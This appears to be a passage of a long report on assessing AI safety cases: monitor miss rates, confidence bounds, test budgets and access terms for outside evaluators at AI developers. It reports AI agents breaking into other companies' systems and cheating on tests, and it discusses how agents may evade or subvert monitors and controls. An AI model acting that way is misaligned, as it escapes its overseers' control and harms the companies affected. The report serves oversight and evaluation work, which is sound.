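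*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested whether this could happen. The researchers trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions at different stages of training. A separate safety monitor, which used no machine learning, watched for obstacles with a laser sensor and could apply the emergency brake. Each version of the driver attempted 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. The researchers then replayed the recorded drives to see which crashes the monitor would have prevented.

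The table compares the second version of the driver with the fifth, which was the safest without a monitor.

| Crashes per kilometre | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, no monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary traffic, with monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles, no monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Twice as many vehicles, with monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

In ordinary traffic, the monitor prevented 76% of the second version's crashes but only 57% of the fifth version's, because the additional training had mostly removed the kinds of crash the monitor was good at preventing. With the monitor on, the better driver crashed more often than the worse one in all four traffic conditions tested. Someone who assumed that the monitor would still prevent the same share of crashes would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39%.

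These cars crashed unrealistically often, and Terrosi and colleagues don't suggest that the figures apply to real cars. They offer them as proof that the effect can occur, so a safety case can't just assume that it won't. AI agents may well be more prone to the effect than cars, because an agent may try to get past its safeguards and a car doesn't. AISI's finding that newer agents are harder to monitor also suggests this.

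The researchers also ask whether using the monitor's alerts to train the driver would strengthen the effect. AI developers face the same question if they train an agent to avoid behaviour their monitor flags. The agent may learn to behave well, or it may keep only the bad behaviour the monitor can't detect, and the number of flags falls in both cases.

In a safety case, the developer can't combine last year's miss rate with this year's lower rate of misbehaviour. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that every change to the machine-learning component requires reassessing the whole system, which they admit is much more work than testing the parts separately.

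### Doubt about the argument itself

Even a careful safety case may be wrong for reasons that its figures don't account for. The staged attempts may not resemble real ones, the labels may be bad, or the analysis may contain a mistake. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out how much such doubt can matter.

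Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a monitor's miss rate is at most 1%. What is the chance that it misses the next attack? The assessor has said nothing about the other 10%, so the cautious assumption is that in that case the monitor misses everything. The chance of a miss is then at most

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109,

or 10.9%. With doubt *x* and a claimed miss rate *y*, the general bound is *x* + *y* − *xy*.

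Nearly all of the 10.9% comes from the 10% doubt about the claim. If the developer runs ten times as many tests and lowers the claimed miss rate to 0.1%, but the doubt stays at 10%, the bound falls only to 10.1%. To guarantee at most a 1% chance of a miss, the assessor would need 99% confidence even in a claim that the monitor never misses.

This confidence is a judgement about the whole argument, unlike the 95% in a confidence bound. The 95% accounts only for luck in the sample, so it would be just as high if every case in the sample were unrealistic.

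The bound is deliberately conservative, since a monitor that does well in tests is unlikely to miss every real attack. A developer can lower it by defending a second, weaker claim. If the assessor is certain that the miss rate is no more than 25% even if the main argument fails, the bound becomes 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 3.4%. Establishing the weaker claim may be more useful than running another thousand test cases, although it is difficult to be certain of even a modest claim.

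### Raising confidence without more test cases

Understanding why a safeguard works can reduce the doubt. Engineers can read the code that sends transcripts to the monitor, or confirm that an agent's account has no permission to open a file. This evidence covers attempts that no tester thought of, as long as the permission system works. Nobody can inspect an AI monitor this way, so the safety case should rely as much as possible on the simpler safeguards.

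A developer can also support the same claim with evidence that would fail for different reasons. Results from staged attempts don't support the claim if the attempts are unrealistic. An audit of unflagged transcripts avoids this problem but fails if the auditors can't recognise subtle harm. If an assessor thinks each piece of evidence has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 5.5%, the same as for the two monitors. Two sets of staged attempts by the same team would probably have an even higher correlation.

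A third approach is to have capable people try to refute the case. Anthropic did this with its first safety case on misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an internal team with access to the same information checked the facts, independently analyzed many of the results and wrote a critique. METR received a fuller version of the case than the public did and could request information from many parts of the company. Both disagreed with Anthropic on some points but accepted its conclusion that the risk was very low.

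When critics try to refute a safety case and fail, how much that should reassure anyone depends on how likely they were to find a fatal flaw if there was one. Suppose an assessor initially sees a 10% chance that the case has a fatal flaw. If the critics had a 90% chance of finding such a flaw, if there was one, and found none, the assessor's estimate should fall to about 1%. If they had a 50% chance, it should fall to about 5%, and if they had a 10% chance, only to about 9%. A safety case should therefore record what the critics could see and how long they had, as well as their verdict.

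### How much confidence to require

People who work on assurance disagree about whether to express the required confidence as a number. The main argument for a numerical target is that the developer has to set it before the test, so the result can fall short. A company that requires its safeguards to stop 99.5% of attempts can't easily present 66% as a success. But the result is only as reliable as its least certain input, and a developer that dislikes it can adjust an estimate nobody can check, such as the number of attempts a year. Clymer and colleagues also warn that very conservative evaluations may "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

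In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can capture confidence in a safety case, and they prefer structured judgement. They want assessors to consider whether the argument is logically sound, whether the evidence is strong enough, what people have done to defeat the argument, and which doubts remain. Someone must consciously accept each remaining doubt and write it down. This record shows readers where a case is weak, which a single percentage can't do. The drawback is that a developer in a hurry will find it much easier to call a doubt acceptable than to raise a measured 66% to 99.5%.

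The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks the field needs open evidence before it turns to verifying developers' claims. On this view, it is too early to ask an assessor to certify that a claim is true, because so little of the evidence behind such claims is public.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some support to this position. METR had extensive access and could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it, so it would benefit from more readers.

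Anthropic's reason is serious, though, and waiting for full openness could leave outsiders with no checks. Details of a monitor's weaknesses could also help an agent or an attacker. Developers could publish miss rates for each type of harm, sample sizes and coverage without revealing many of these details. For now, the most sensible requirement is probably to combine numerical targets for whatever tests can measure, written judgements about everything else, and enough published evidence for outsiders to dispute both.

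### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the fullest attempts so far to make this kind of argument about real models. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings has eight main claims, which mostly express confidence in words. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. If they do, it considers catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

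The safety case depends mostly on the first of these claims, because the second is so modest. The wording is also imprecise. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 75%, the chance that such a misalignment exists and its harm goes unmitigated is one in 400. If they mean 5% and 55%, it is about one in 44. These percentages are illustrative, but a reader can't tell which pair is closer to the intended meaning. Better evidence about Anthropic's monitors and control measures would strengthen the second claim and make the case less dependent on the first.

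Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web. In Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR staff examined that section under fairly restrictive terms. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic didn't veto or redact anything, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback, which didn't alter their conclusions. Reviewers who see only a report can find gaps in its reasoning, but not a mislabelled test case or a monitor that wasn't running, so this kind of review should reduce an assessor's doubt less than the review of Anthropic's first safety case did. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and expect future ones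 to have different terms.

METR had much more access when it reviewed the section on automated research, which covers the danger of AI greatly speeding up its own development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's main conclusion that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

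This disagreement about whether the warning should have been given matters even if everyone agrees about the risk, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while risk is still low. A developer that is late to recognise that it has reached one of its own thresholds may also be late with the safeguards that depend on it. The disagreement is also a reason to define thresholds so that an outsider with the same data would reach the same conclusion about whether they have been met.

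### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. It describes its published guidelines as initial and expects to change them.

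*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's training safety guidelines and says that the company is putting them into practice internally. The documentation must explain how training avoids rewarding misbehaviour, how the sandbox contains the model, and how monitors watch it. Someone from another team then writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can stop the run.

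The dissenting report may be the most valuable of these measures, since it gives somebody the job of refuting the case. Having several vetoes probably adds less protection than it appears to. If all the leaders are under pressure from the same launch date, their mistakes will be correlated, as two similar monitors' mistakes are.

Several of the guidelines address failures before and during the July incident. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of agents' activity in training, evaluations and internal deployment, and a plan for pausing every affected run when a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case. After a serious incident, it would publish the findings of its investigation.

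The requirement for monitors is less exact. They should have high recall, meaning a low miss rate, on known types of misbehaviour. This doesn't specify what miss rate OpenAI would accept, and a monitor could meet the requirement while missing types that nobody has seen before. Automatic pauses have a similar limit because they depend on the monitor raising an alert.

OpenAI has been more specific about response time. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release. For research jobs, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI trains models in environments without internet access, and that a run stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

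That is fast, but the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the instruction. In the earlier case of an agent that reached an outside chatbot, most of the delay came after a person had started reviewing the flag. In a safety case, OpenAI would have to count all the time from the harmful action to the stop, including the time the reviewer takes to decide.

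## How much work the evaluation takes, and who should do it

Somebody had to produce the 200 staged attempts, 100 scored reviews and 60 response drills used in the imaginary company's safety case. The monitor itself may be quick to build. One engineer could take an existing model, write its instructions, connect it to the agents' transcripts and set a threshold in perhaps two weeks, or 80 hours. No published study appears to compare the work of evaluating safeguards with the work of building them, so for now the best a developer can do is estimate the work for each part and add it up.

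### A budget for one test

Suppose each distinct test case takes eight staff hours. The figures below are invented, but the list of parts should apply to most tests of a monitor.

| Part of the work | Hours per case | Hours for 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Building safe copies of the systems that agents use (15 copies at 50 hours each) | 2.5 | 750 |
| Inventing an attack and getting an agent to carry it out | 2.5 | 750 |
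| Checking that the harm would really have happened | 1 | 300 |
| Labelling, by two people for half an hour each | 1 | 300 |
| Reading the misses and a sample of the catches | 0.5 | 150 |
| Repairing broken tools and repeating failed runs | 0.5 | 150 |
| **Total** | **8** | **2,400** |

The test takes about 14 months of one person's work, 30 times as much as the monitor took. If the monitor catches all 300 attacks, the developer can claim a miss rate of at most 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would require about 3,000 attacks, and so much more work.

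| Bound on the miss rate | Cases needed with no misses | Staff hours | Compared with building the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 232 | 3 times |
| 5% | 59 | 472 | 6 times |
| 1% | 299 | about 2,400 | 30 times |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 24,000 | 300 times |
| 0.005% | about 59,900 | about 480,000 | 6,000 times |

The ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. The 300 cases would take 7.5 times as long as the monitor at two hours each, and 75 times as long at 20 hours each. The 80-hour figure is also for a fairly crude monitor. If a developer spends 800 hours making it reliable and connecting it to every tool, the ratio for a 1% bound falls to three.

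Running a monitor can take more work than building or testing it. In the earlier example, a false alarm rate of 0.1% produced 167 hours of review a day, so reviewers would spend 2,400 hours in about two weeks. A test that helps the developer cut false alarms could therefore quickly save more work than it takes.

Computing is a small part of the cost of a staged test. Running an agent ten times on each of the 300 cases, at an illustrative $5 a run, costs $15,000, while the testers' time, at $100 an hour, costs $240,000. In an audit of unflagged transcripts, computing is most of the initial cost. Having a model read 1.5 million transcripts at ten cents each would cost $150,000 and take hardly any staff time until the model finds something.

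When the agent changes, the testers have to redo much of the work. If they can keep the environments and half of the work on attacks, each case takes 4.25 hours and the whole retest takes 1,275 hours. A developer that tests one model and then replaces it three times in a year would spend about 6,200 hours on the four tests.

### When a smaller test is enough

Many decisions don't need a 1% bound. For the agent that might wipe a week of test results, the safeguards had to stop only 75% of attempts. If the other three steps in the chain succeed 99%, 90% and 95% of the time, the monitor has to catch about 89%. Catching all 25 cases in a test would support that rate at 95% confidence, and the test would take 200 staff hours.

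A small test can also reject a bad monitor before anyone pays for a large one. If a monitor's true miss rate is 10%, there is an 88% chance that it will miss at least one of 20 attacks. Those 20 cases take 160 hours, and if the monitor catches them all, they can count towards the 299. (If the builders change the monitor because of what they learned, the cases can't count.)

Some tests aren't worth doing because no result would change what the developer does. If a company will remove an agent's access to its most valuable files whatever the test shows, it gains little from measuring how well the monitor would have caught the theft of those files. It would do better to spend an afternoon checking that the access is gone.

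When the harm would be severe and the monitor is the main safeguard against it, a small test is not enough. A large test is usually impractical in that situation, so it is better to limit the agent's access.

### What real exercises have taken

Outside evaluators have published some figures for staff and time. The hours below assume full-time work at 40 hours a week and exclude the developer's own staff.

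| Exercise | People and time | Approximate hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | 120 | A 26-page internal report, with attack transcripts and a small test set |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Two people, three weeks | 240 | A 61-page internal report |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face incident | Three people, six days | 140 | A public report |
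| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people, four months | 4,000 | Two public reports planned |

The two monitoring exercises took far less time than the imaginary 300-case test because the evaluators were looking for weaknesses rather than building a large set of cases. At eight hours a case, one person could build only 15 cases in three weeks. The evaluators had unusually good access. At OpenAI, Rein and Kaufman could read the company's code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

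This kind of search can be well worth the effort. According to METR, Anthropic fixed one of the faults found in March in less than a day. But the exercise produced judgements rather than a measured miss rate. Rein, who carried it out, suspected that about five to 20 basic vulnerabilities remained. He thought Anthropic's monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks from a highly misaligned model within days or weeks, but that the chance of catching any single attack was much lower. Anthropic can use the findings to decide what to repair, but they wouldn't support a claim that the safeguards stop 95% of attempts.

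The March exercise also suggests why the work needs skilled people. Rein gave agents 16 good ideas for subverting Anthropic's controls and 16 bad ones, and asked them to tell the good from the bad. The best agent was right 59% of the time, and random guessing would do at least that well nearly one time in five. A researcher who works on monitoring answered 12 of the questions and got about 90% right. Agents have improved a lot since March, so they may now be able to invent more of the attacks, which would remove one of the two largest items in the budget. A person would still have to check that the attacks are good.

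Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes work on a different scale, with a team of six assessing the four claims about subversion. Four thousand hours is enough for a large test of one of those claims, or a modest test of each.

Developers usually supply the computing power. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which developers measure use of their models. An evaluator that runs out of tokens has to examine fewer transcripts, so its token allowance can limit the findings as much as the number of staff. Evaluators' reports would be more useful if they included the token allowance along with the staff hours.

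Redwood Research's *An overview of areas of control work* gives the closest thing to a figure for the whole field. It suggests that "maybe" a third of current resources for AI control should go to developing and using settings for control evaluations. A setting consists of an environment, its tasks, and the rules for attackers and defenders. A third would be more than twice an even share among the eight areas of work the overview lists.

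This is one researcher's judgement of what people should do, not evidence of what they do now. It also isn't a ratio of measurement to building, because the third includes using the settings to improve safeguards. If half of it went on improvements, only a sixth of the total would be measurement. The suggestion doesn't conflict with the 30-to-one ratio in the budget, because that ratio covers one cheap monitor, while a field that tests many safeguards in the same settings can spread the work on those settings across all of them.

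### Sharing the tests

If ten developers each build their own 300 cases, at eight hours per case, they spend 24,000 hours in total. If they share one set and each spends 100 hours fitting it to its own systems, the total is 3,400 hours. They can also compare their monitors properly, since every monitor is tested on the same attacks. Redwood Research describes good settings as a key bottleneck and expects that once a good setting exists, work on improving safeguards in it will be fairly easy to scale up.

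Variety is another reason to have many teams contribute cases. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, Anthropic remarked that "no single research team can explore the full space" of useful evaluation ideas, as VentureBeat reported. This doesn't support having all teams rely on one standard set, however. If that set lacks some type of harm, ten developers who rely on it will all fail to test for that harm, whereas ten separate sets would probably not all have the same gap.

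The more familiar objection is that builders will tune their monitors to a shared test. Even without cheating, a team that tries several versions of its monitor and keeps whichever scores best will gradually fit it to the test. After a few years, a high score may be weak evidence that the monitor catches attacks outside the test. Shared attacks can also end up in the training data of future agents.

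A competition might help, such as the one Redwood Research suggests, in which some teams submit attacks and others submit safeguards. Builders would gain little by tuning a monitor to last year's attacks if this year's attackers could respond. A competition would be more expensive to run than a fixed test, and results from different years would be harder to compare.

A simpler arrangement is to publish the environments and keep the attacks private. The environments account for nearly a third of the work in the illustrative budget, and someone trying to defeat a monitor would learn much less from them than from the attacks. An outside organisation could hold the attacks, run them on each developer's monitor and report only totals. Replacing a quarter of the 300 cases each year would take 600 hours, or 60 for each of the ten developers, which seems a reasonable amount of work to keep the test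 useful.

A developer needs its own test even when a well-kept shared one exists. A monitor that does well in a standard environment may do badly in the developer's main codebase, so the developer still needs a legitimacy argument and some cases from its own systems. The shared test is more useful for choosing a monitor than for showing that it is good enough.

### Whether measuring risk is worth it yet

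Some researchers would put much less effort into measuring risk for now. Before the incidents of July 2026, Redwood Research argued that control evaluations are mainly for measuring risk and developing better safeguards. Because models weren't "actually risky" at the time, Redwood said, work aimed directly at measuring their risk provided relatively little of the value. It recommended using evaluations to find good techniques, practise the method and build settings for more dangerous future models.

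This argument is strong if its premise is right. When nearly all agents are harmless, learning that a monitor misses 5% of attacks rather than 10% prevents very little damage this year. A better technique might still be useful in three years, when the measurement will be out of date.

The premise is much harder to accept after 2026. Agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. Anthropic found incidents of its own, and Charnock and colleagues mention an August report that one of Meta's models had compromised another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. These incidents count against the premise even if the agents were mostly trying to complete or cheat on their tests, rather than scheming against their developers, which was Redwood Research's concern. A company suffers the damage from a break-in whatever the agent's motive, and the same monitors are supposed to catch both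 kinds of behavior.

The 2026 incidents are a good argument for checks of the whole chain that take little work, and a weaker one for very large tests of the monitor alone. A 0.1% bound on the miss rate would have made no difference in July, when the relevant monitors weren't running. Counting which activity reached a monitor would have revealed that they weren't running, and would probably have taken a few days. A drill might have revealed that responders would let a suspicious run continue.

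The cost of an incident matters too. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI said the July incident brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". At an illustrative cost of $50 million per incident, a test that takes $240,000 of staff time is worth doing if it lowers the chance of an incident by about half a percentage point. That is a modest requirement, but the test lowers the chance only if someone acts on the result.

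Measuring the monitor and improving it overlap for most of a project, because the first 50 cases will usually reveal weaknesses that builders can fix. After several rounds of repairs, new cases reveal fewer weaknesses and mostly tighten the bound. Unless a decision depends on the tighter bound, a developer should probably stop there and use the remaining hours on another type of harm or another safeguard.

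### Inside and outside testers

A developer's own staff can do most of this work more cheaply than anyone else. They know the systems, can retest on the day a model changes, and don't need a separate contract. But they work for a company that wants the safeguards to pass, and its executives may put speed first, as OpenAI's reportedly did before the July incident.

Outsiders have less reason to be lenient, but those who see only a finished model can't learn much about the safeguards around it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only finished models could not have caught incidents like the one in July, which arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on the company's procedures and controls as much as on the model.

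In an embedded assessment, an outside evaluator works inside the developer, with access to its internal systems. This access helped in the March exercise at Anthropic, where some of the weaknesses METR found were "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider working from a copy of the system might never have found them, and would have had to trust that the copy was accurate.

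The word "embedded" now covers very different arrangements. The table compares three of them with METR's ordinary test of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

| Evaluator and developer | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 (not embedded) | The model and its reasoning through an API, and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text |
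| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people with "employee-like" access, company equipment and workspace | Anthropic can require certain redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people with access that depends on an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

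Anthropic's arrangement gives the evaluators the most access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and the evaluators'. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic's redactions in METR's October assessment showed that this authority can matter a great deal.

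OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. METR's first assessment will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. According to Mowshowitz, METR can set its own priorities within the access it has agreed with OpenAI, and the two have provisionally agreed on another test of the monitors. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

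### The dispute over access at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the November programme fell far short of that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the evaluators are credible, but agrees that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

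By early December, Apollo Research was complaining that its access had narrowed further. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits could prevent Apollo from determining whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such behaviour.

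Outsiders can't settle who is right, since they haven't seen the full agreement. Apollo Research planned to cover the four claims in two reports, one on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability. If Meinke's description is accurate, access to part of one model's training could support some of the first report. It would give almost no evidence that no model ever attempted subversion during internal deployment, because that claim covers every model and every deployment, and six people working for four months can't make up for records they aren't allowed to read.

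Some of the publication terms could also make it harder to warn the public. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but the reported warnings before July came from employees. Under these terms, an evaluator that had heard from them that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models would have needed OpenAI's attestation or its own evidence to tell the public.

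Transluce's terms don't allow it to publish results on internal-only models, although some of the OpenAI agents in the July incident were unreleased models. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see them. This is a safeguard, but the public will have to trust the committee to act on the findings.

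Both evaluators did obtain the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of their work, which Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. This makes the limits more acceptable, because readers can tell whether evaluators looked for problems and found none or were unable to look.

### How independent the evaluators are

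Evaluators who take no money from a developer can still depend on it. METR and Transluce both work without payment, but they need the developer's models, computing and permission to enter the building. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluators back, and they may think of this when they word a finding, even if the developer never threatens it. OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's staff who takes part, which is reasonable for security but could exclude an awkward critic.

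Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, and it says they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. The prospect of a job there is also a conflict of interest, because the people best qualified to assess a developer are also the people it would most like to hire. Charnock and colleagues mention a US rule under which certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. They propose cooling-off periods mainly to keep evaluators from taking secrets to a developer's competitors, but a similar wait before joining the developer itself would help keep them independent.

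Charnock and colleagues recommend stronger terms than most current arrangements provide. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and a developer that refused a request would have to give a specific reason. Assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and the developer would publish its response.

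These recommendations would address most of the complaints about OpenAI's programme. With continuous access, for example, an evaluator could check OpenAI's statement that it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards.

It seems unwise for contracts to let developers withdraw before the findings are published, an option that Charnock and colleagues mention for easing developers' worries about their reputations. Suppose that half of 100 assessments find a serious problem, and that developers withdraw from 30 of those 50. Only 20 of the 70 published reports, or 29%, would describe a serious problem. Even the favourable reports would become less convincing, because readers wouldn't know how many others had been withheld. If a developer needs an exit clause, the evaluator should at least be free to say that the developer used it.

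The harder problem is finding enough evaluators. Five developers each hosting six people continuously would need 30, and Charnock and colleagues say that few organisations are qualified to do this work. Those organisations might have to take staff off research and pre-release testing. A statement quoted in *The situation we are in* describes METR, other independent organisations and developers' own safety teams as "woefully under-resourced" compared with the scale and pace of AI development. If evaluators are tired, their quarterly reports could easily become a formality.

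Voluntary arrangements also put cooperative developers at a disadvantage, because only developers that let evaluators in risk embarrassing findings and legal trouble from an evaluation. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, which a court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. Legal requirements could make this fairer. Illinois now requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its AI safety law, although such an audit may involve much less work than testing a monitor.

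### Dividing the work

There are few outside evaluators, so it makes little sense to have them build hundreds of test cases. A developer's staff can build the cases, measure coverage, and rerun the tests after each change. Outsiders are more valuable for tasks where the developer has a reason to judge itself leniently, such as deciding which harms to include, judging whether the cases are realistic, and keeping the held-out attacks.

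Outsiders can check the rest by sampling. Suppose a developer has 300 cases, and 10% have a serious fault, such as a wrong label or an attack that would never have worked. If an outsider picks 30 at random, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one faulty case. At an hour each, the check takes 30 hours, compared with 2,400 for building the set. The outsider must choose the sample, and the developer must have saved the full transcripts. If the outsider finds one fault, they should check many more cases before relying on the miss rate.

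The same method works for the other steps. An evaluator can choose 50 sessions from the server records and ask to see the monitor's verdicts, or start a response drill without telling the responders. Both require brief access to live systems. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. The developer's staff can also keep running a repeatable check after the evaluators leave, and the next evaluators can rerun it to see whether the result has changed.
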